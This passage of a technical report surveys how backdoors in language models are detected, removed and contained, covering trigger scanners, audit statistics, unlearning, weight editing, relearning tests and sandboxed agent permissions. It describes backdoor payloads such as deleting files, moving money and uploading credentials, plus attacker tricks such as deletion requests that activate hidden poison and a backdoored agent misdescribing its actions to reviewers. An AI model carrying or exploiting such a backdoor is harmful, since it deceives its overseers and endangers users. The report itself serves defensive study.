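A planted trigger tends to bypass the safety mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

A 2024 competition on finding backdoors, reported by Rando and Tramèr, also tested trigger recovery. According to *ToxScreen*, it covered only backdoors that produce harmful behaviour and assumed that the defender had a clean model from the same family. Both limits make success in the competition weaker evidence that trigger recovery would work on a downloaded model with an unknown payload.

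### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that doesn't need a list of triggers. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data, and on backdoored models memorising the poisoned data especially well.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
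2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It scores short pieces of those strings by how they affect the model's answers to ordinary prompts.
4. It adds the ten most suspicious pieces to more prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = a × attention from the rest of the prompt + b × randomness of the output + c × log-probability of the usual answer

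Here a, b and c set how much each sign counts, and a lower score is more suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses one part of a text when processing another. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, then give a predictable answer unlike its usual one.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase (88%), and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the same kinds of model, it beat two earlier methods: BAIT, which assumes a fixed payload, and ICLScan, which needs to be given the payload. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, the scanner detected 67% of backdoors, BAIT 43% and ICLScan none.

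An audit doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. However, the models that went through adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* learned to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so an auditor can't count on a partial one working.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. The true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face.

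The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume none, but their final step used one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. The scanner could miss a payload that neither test measures, even if the trigger were among the ten candidates. They also studied only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A model might reproduce much less of the poisoned data if it came from a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining.

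Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an online service. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response.

A trigger is harder to detect when it is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This was not a full test, because the texts were at most 30 tokens long and the researchers didn't run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a subject leaks much less readily than a fixed phrase.

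Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning when the auditor already knows the payload. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A trigger that is a subject may still be easier to find by accident, because related subjects can also set off the backdoor. In one model in *ToxScreen*, a backdoor designed to respond to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests.

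*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a way to find trigger tokens from a model's weights without running the model. The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it fails against an attacker who knows how it works.

| Method | Detection | False alarms | What it assumes about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC above 99% | No signal in one clean model | It appears in a prompt that the probe reads |
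| Token search in *ToxScreen* | Ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many, in models that are easy to jailbreak | It is a single token on the list |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed phrase | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models | It is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | Not reported separately | As above |

### What a clean audit entitles a developer to say

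How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour. Let d be the share of such models that the audit detects, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a clean result,

P(hidden behaviour) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the probability that the model has a hidden problem is 10% before the audit, and the audit gives no false alarms. If the only possible problem is a backdoor whose payload is a fixed phrase, and the audit detects 88% of those, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.3%. If the only possible problem is a narrow loyalty that the audit never detects, the probability stays at 10%. If the two are equally likely, it falls to 5.9%. An auditor who applies the 88% to every kind of backdoor will therefore be far too confident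 that the model is clean.

The developer can estimate d and f by giving the auditors a mix of clean models and copies with planted behaviours, without telling them which is which. As with a filter, detecting the planted behaviour in all of about 30 copies would establish a detection rate of at least 90% for that kind of behaviour. The auditors should then have the same access, time and background information when they audit the real model.

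If the auditors find nothing in the real model, the developer can report that result, along with which kinds of hidden behaviour the auditors looked for, what access they had, and how often they found the planted examples. The result is evidence against those kinds of behaviour at the strengths tested. The developer still cannot claim that the model has no backdoor or hidden goal, particularly one with a trigger that no test included.

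## Remove a backdoor once it is found or suspected

The possible repairs depend on how much the developer knows after an audit. That can range from a complete list of the poisoned examples to a vague suspicion about a downloaded model.

| What the developer knows | Possible repairs |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the poisoned examples | Delete them and retrain, or unlearn them |
| The trigger | Train the model to respond normally to it, or edit the weights |
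| The bad behaviour, but not the trigger | Latent adversarial training, or planting and removing a similar backdoor |
| Nothing definite | Further clean training, pruning, distillation, or planting and removing an unrelated backdoor |

A developer who knows more can also use the methods lower down the table.

### Unlearning the poisoned examples

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights to make the poisoned examples less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always move closer to zero, so it can destroy the model's other abilities. Developers therefore usually add a term that preserves performance on clean data, and minimise

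J(θ) = L_clean(θ) − λ × L_poison(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L_clean is its average loss on clean examples, and L_poison is its average loss on poisoned ones. A lower loss means the model predicts the examples better. The positive number λ sets how strongly training counteracts the poison.

Preference-based unlearning is gentler than plain gradient ascent. The developer can run DPO with the payload as the worse answer and a normal response as the better one. Another version omits the better answer and only trains the model to make the payload less likely than it is in a frozen copy. The updates shrink as the payload becomes improbable, so this version is less likely than gradient ascent to ruin the model.

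*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of unlearning against poison, reported discouraging results. It tested eight methods, each given every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were a small image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews, with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data poisoned. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy, and others caused errors on chosen images or on reviews containing a chosen word. Another added random noise that barely affected behaviour but left a measurable trace in the model.

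None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison. In the strongest general attack, 1,250 poisoned images cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without them gave 89.2%. Continued training on the clean images came closest to that, at 86.7%, but it typically failed against the targeted attacks and the noise. Gradient ascent gave 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes, with or without the term for clean data.

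Most of the methods did well on a standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still predicts the deleted examples unusually well. But the noise showed that the examples still influenced the model, so a developer shouldn't treat a good result on that test as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and checked both on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights much further than ordinary ones, so a small budget might not be enough to move the weights back. The weight change needed to undo the poison was also nearly at right angles to the direction of clean training. By the gradient approximation given earlier, clean training would then have little effect on the backdoor, so unlearning has to use the poisoned examples.

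### When some of the poison is missing

Investigators may not find every poisoned example, and the ones they miss can be enough to plant the backdoor again when the model is retrained. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of a training set had been manipulated, retraining after finding and removing 80% of the manipulated examples still left the harm in place. This fits the earlier results on poison counts.

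Selective synaptic dampening did better than retraining in this situation. It finds the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the other data, then shrinks them. It removed a standard image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison, presumably because all the poisoned images relied on the same weights. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) made the method less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Both studies used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model.

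Deleting only part of an attacker's data can also activate the attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect. The attacker then asks for the canceling examples to be deleted, perhaps as a privacy request, and the poisoned ones take effect. It is safer to delete everything from a suspect supplier and to test the model again after any deletion.

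### When the developer knows the trigger

The obvious way to remove a backdoor is to put the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to give ordinary answers. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared this with editing the weights directly. They planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. When triggered, each backdoor made the model produce an insult, refuse to help or insert a secret key into code.

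Their method, NEEDLE, compares a model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction b that represents the backdoor. Each layer adds to the activations through matrices of weights, and NEEDLE replaces each such matrix W in the middle and later layers with

W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u is the part of b at right angles to four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. After the edit, the matrix can no longer push activations along b, but its effect along the four refusal directions is unchanged. This protection matters because removing b alone made one model answer harmful requests 14 percentage points more often. With the protection and a further correction, the increase was about 6 points.

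The table gives averages over the six backdoors. A negative loss means that the model's scores improved.

| Repair | Success rate, Gemma | Success rate, Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma | Ability lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Trigger with normal answers | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
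| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |

CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps activations similar from one layer to the next. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. On Gemma, CROW removed most of the backdoors, but harmful answers rose by about 20 points.

The averages for training with the trigger are misleading. After that repair, the insult and refusal backdoors worked in 1% of tests or fewer, but the code backdoors still worked in 84% to 91.5%, probably because the training prompts were general instructions. NEEDLE used coding prompts to remove the code backdoors, so the comparison was not entirely fair. A developer who uses this repair should include training prompts for the kind of task in which the payload appears. The repair also raised harmful answers by 12 to 19 points in the tests of refusal backdoors.

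NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoors, which still succeeded at rates of up to 15.5%. These backdoors make the model refuse, so their effect overlaps with the behaviour that NEEDLE protects.

### When the developer knows only the bad behaviour

Latent adversarial training compensates for not knowing the trigger by changing the model's activations. It alternates between two steps. The first searches for a small change to the activations that makes the bad behaviour as likely as possible. The second trains the weights to keep the loss on good answers low even with that change applied.

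*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind, called BEEAR, and a new alternative. The models in the tests complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The defender knew about this behavior but did not know the trigger. In the new method, the defender uses 200 examples with a known trigger to plant a second backdoor that produces the same behavior, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears.

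| Repair of Llama-3.1-8B | Nonsense string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Second backdoor, then removal | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

The three middle columns give attack success rates for different kinds of trigger. BEEAR had its best result against the backdoor triggered by the nonsense string, but it also badly damaged that model, which had the lowest helpfulness score of the models treated with BEEAR. Iwahana and colleagues' own method preserved helpfulness in Llama but lowered the score from about 4.6 to 4.1 in a model from Mistral.

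The method seems to work because different triggers for the same payload change the model's activations in similar ways. This also limits the method, because a second backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove an original one that made it comply with harmful requests. The defender therefore has to guess the payload correctly or plant several backdoors with different payloads.

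### When there is only a suspicion

Further training on clean data is the simplest option, but the two tables above show how much of a backdoor it can leave behind. Pruning removes parts of the network that seem unimportant on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. The version in the second table set the smallest half of the LoRA weights to zero and barely weakened the backdoors.

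Distillation trains a new model, starting from clean weights, to imitate the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. A backdoor with a rare trigger probably wouldn't transfer, because the trigger would never appear in those prompts. The earlier experiments on subliminal learning, and those by Draganov and colleagues, suggest that a preference that affects ordinary answers could transfer. The developer also needs a trustworthy starting model and enough varied prompts to pass on the useful abilities. *Lethe (2025)* describes a related method that takes fewer resources. It trains a model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with the suspect model's.

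Planting a backdoor and then removing it can also help remove another whose payload is unknown. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models, each with four kinds of backdoor, such as switching language or writing in capitals. Training each model to ignore one trigger, using only about 200 examples that contained it, often suppressed other backdoors too. Training on similar text without triggers had no effect.

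Two of the models came from the Gaperon family, whose language-switching backdoors were planted during pretraining. In the larger one, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. Removing a backdoor that the researchers had planted after pretraining weakened both, which is encouraging for defenders who can only add a backdoor to a finished model. But attempts to remove other kinds of backdoor almost never removed those that produced a fixed phrase. All the triggers the researchers planted were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd phrases like these.

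In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried a similar defence on an 8-billion-parameter agent with backdoors that made it delete files, change passwords or transfer money. Across 115 experiments, just planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. The original survived intact in about 15% and partially in 10%. In the other 19%, the original trigger set off the defender's payload, so that payload should always be harmless.

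After the agent was trained to ignore the second trigger, the original backdoor worked in less than 5% of tests in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. Teaching the agent to point out the trigger and decline was less reliable, succeeding in 14 of 18 runs. In one repaired agent, the intermediate layers still showed traces of the original trigger even though the agent behaved normally.

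Removing a backdoor that the defender planted does not prove that an attacker's unknown backdoor is also gone. *Backdoor in the Loop (2026)* describes an attempt to repair a model that finds documents for a search agent. The defender's backdoor worked every time after it was planted and never after it was removed, but the attacker's backdoor persisted.

### How a repair can mislead

A developer who tests a repaired model only on the trigger used in the repair can miss other versions of the trigger that still work. The file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues responded to file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so a repair that covered only a few known paths might leave the rest active. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting (2026)* describes how an attacker can also query a repaired model and use its answers to find altered inputs that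 activate what remains of the backdoor, without needing the weights or any knowledge of the repair.

A backdoor can also come back after very little training. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted backdoors in the LoRA adapters of small models, then used several published methods to edit the adapters' weights. Most of the edits cut the attack success rate to 0%. They then trained each repaired 500-million-parameter model for one pass on five poisoned examples, and the attack success rate for most of these models returned to between 92% and 100%.

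Relearning a backdoor shows that a repair was incomplete only if the repaired model relearns it faster than a clean model learns it. Five examples were enough to plant the backdoor in a clean model, whose backdoor rate was 0% after one pass over them and 100% after two. These rates come from just 12 prompts, but the training loss shows the same pattern. During the first pass, it was 0.40 for a model repaired by removing one direction per layer component and 2.27 for the clean model.

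Fu and Gao found that removing one direction left 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output. This was too little to produce the payload, but it let the model relearn the backdoor faster. When they removed more directions until about 12% was left, the repaired model's payload rate was still 0% after the first pass of relearning, like the clean model's. Deleting the adapter had the same result because it restores the original weights. If a backdoor came with a downloaded adapter, deleting the adapter is the safest repair, though it also removes the skills the adapter added.

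They also tested a version of NEEDLE, which left the backdoor with a 58% success rate before any relearning. That is far worse than Kim and colleagues reported, but the two tests differed a lot. This version used a model an eighth of the size, edited only the adapter, and protected directions linked to clean behaviour in general instead of refusals. Kim and colleagues' main tests did not include relearning, so their low success rates don't show whether the backdoor would return quickly.

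*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions (2026)* reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. After other repairs, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored the backdoor to a high success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own method.

Fast relearning matters in practice if the same attacker can supply data again. Clean training can also revive a suppressed backdoor, as happened when researchers trained the pirate-talk models to talk normally.

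### Check the repair against a clean model

A developer can test a repair in three ways. The tests need a control model trained in the same way without the poison.

1. **Use triggers that played no part in the repair.** Before starting, collect versions of the trigger with different wording, positions, languages and tasks. Use half of them in the repair and keep the rest for testing. By the 3/n rule, a payload that never appears in 300 independent tests has a true rate below about 1%.
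2. **Compare relearning speeds.** Train copies of the repaired model and the control on the same few poisoned examples, and measure both after every few steps. If the repaired model picks up the behaviour sooner, some of the backdoor remains. The payload should be a harmless substitute, and the developer should delete the copies afterwards.
3. **Apply the repair to the control as well.** Any drop in the control's abilities is a cost of the method even when there is no backdoor to remove.

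The third test matters most when the developer only suspects a backdoor, because the model may be clean. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight repairs on poisoned image classifiers and on nearly identical controls trained with at most ten poisoned images. Seven of the repairs lowered the controls' accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the controls. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.10 points in the poisoned models but by only 0.13 in the controls.

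Xu and colleagues also found repairs that appeared to improve the poisoned models. A setting in the benchmark had left those models undertrained, and fine-tuning completed their training. Scores can therefore rise after a repair for reasons other than the removal of the backdoor.

A full-size control would be the clean model the developer originally wanted. If the poison entered during post-training, training that control may be affordable, and the developer can release it instead of the repaired model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer would normally run the tests on smaller models with planted backdoors. If the real trigger is unknown, the developer can run the first two tests only on planted backdoors. Results from planted backdoors apply to the real one only as far as it resembles them.

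### Return to a checkpoint or retrain

Instead of repairing the model, developers can go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoned data entered training and repeat the rest of training without it. The compute this takes depends mostly on when the poisoned data entered.

Pretraining Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took about

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

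or the 1,700 processor-hours given earlier, compared with about 100 for post-training. An unlearning run like Bouger and colleagues' uses 20 batches of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, which makes about 84 million tokens. That is 0.084% of the pretraining data.

| Where the poison entered | What the developer repeats | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | All of post-training | 100 |
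| Last fifth of pretraining | That fifth, then post-training | 440 |
| Throughout pretraining | Everything | 1,800 |
| Anywhere, with unlearning instead | Nothing | About 1.4 |

If the poison entered during fine-tuning, I would retrain. That takes about 6% of the original computation, and the developer no longer has to prove that a repair worked. If the poison is scattered through the pretraining data, retraining takes far more computation. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on all 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 800,000 processor-hours at the same speed. A developer might reasonably repair such a model, restrict its use, and clean the data before training the next one.

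Retraining doesn't help against poisoned data that the investigation missed, so the developer should remove whole sources where it can and test the new model as carefully as the old one.

### Limit what a suspect model can do

A developer who can't retrain the model or show that the backdoor is gone can still restrict what the model can do. The attack in Hu and colleagues' experiment works only if the agent has permission to run commands and can connect to the server that holds the attacker's program.

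Under least-privilege access, an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its current task. An agent that summarises documents should be able to read those documents but not delete files, run programs or send email. Any password or access key it needs should work for only one service and expire soon. The agent that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload users' credentials could do little harm if it never had access to valuable ones.

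A coding agent that needs to run programs should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable and can reach only approved internet addresses. Those addresses should be chosen carefully, because a backdoored agent that can publish to a public code-hosting site could use it to send data out.

The developer can also require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. This would suit the payloads in Huang and colleagues' agents, which emailed outsiders, changed passwords and transferred money. The reviewer should see the exact command, recipient or amount, taken directly from the system that will carry out the action, because a backdoored model could describe it falsely. Reviewers who must approve hundreds of routine steps will probably stop reading them, so the developer should require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

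Approval works less well when the payload looks like part of the task, as it did when software-setup requests triggered the file-path backdoor. For such tasks, the developer could provide approved copies of the software in advance and block all other downloads.

Some defences check the model's output as it writes. *CleanGen (2024)* replaces tokens to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than a second model does. This can stop a payload without anyone knowing the trigger, but it only works if the second model doesn't have the same backdoor. Two models pretrained on the same poisoned web pages might share one.

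None of these limits prevents harm from output the model is supposed to produce, such as biased advice or code with a subtle flaw. Independent reviewers would have to check that output as they would check work from an untrusted contractor. If the work is too important to get wrong and too difficult to check, the developer should use a different model.
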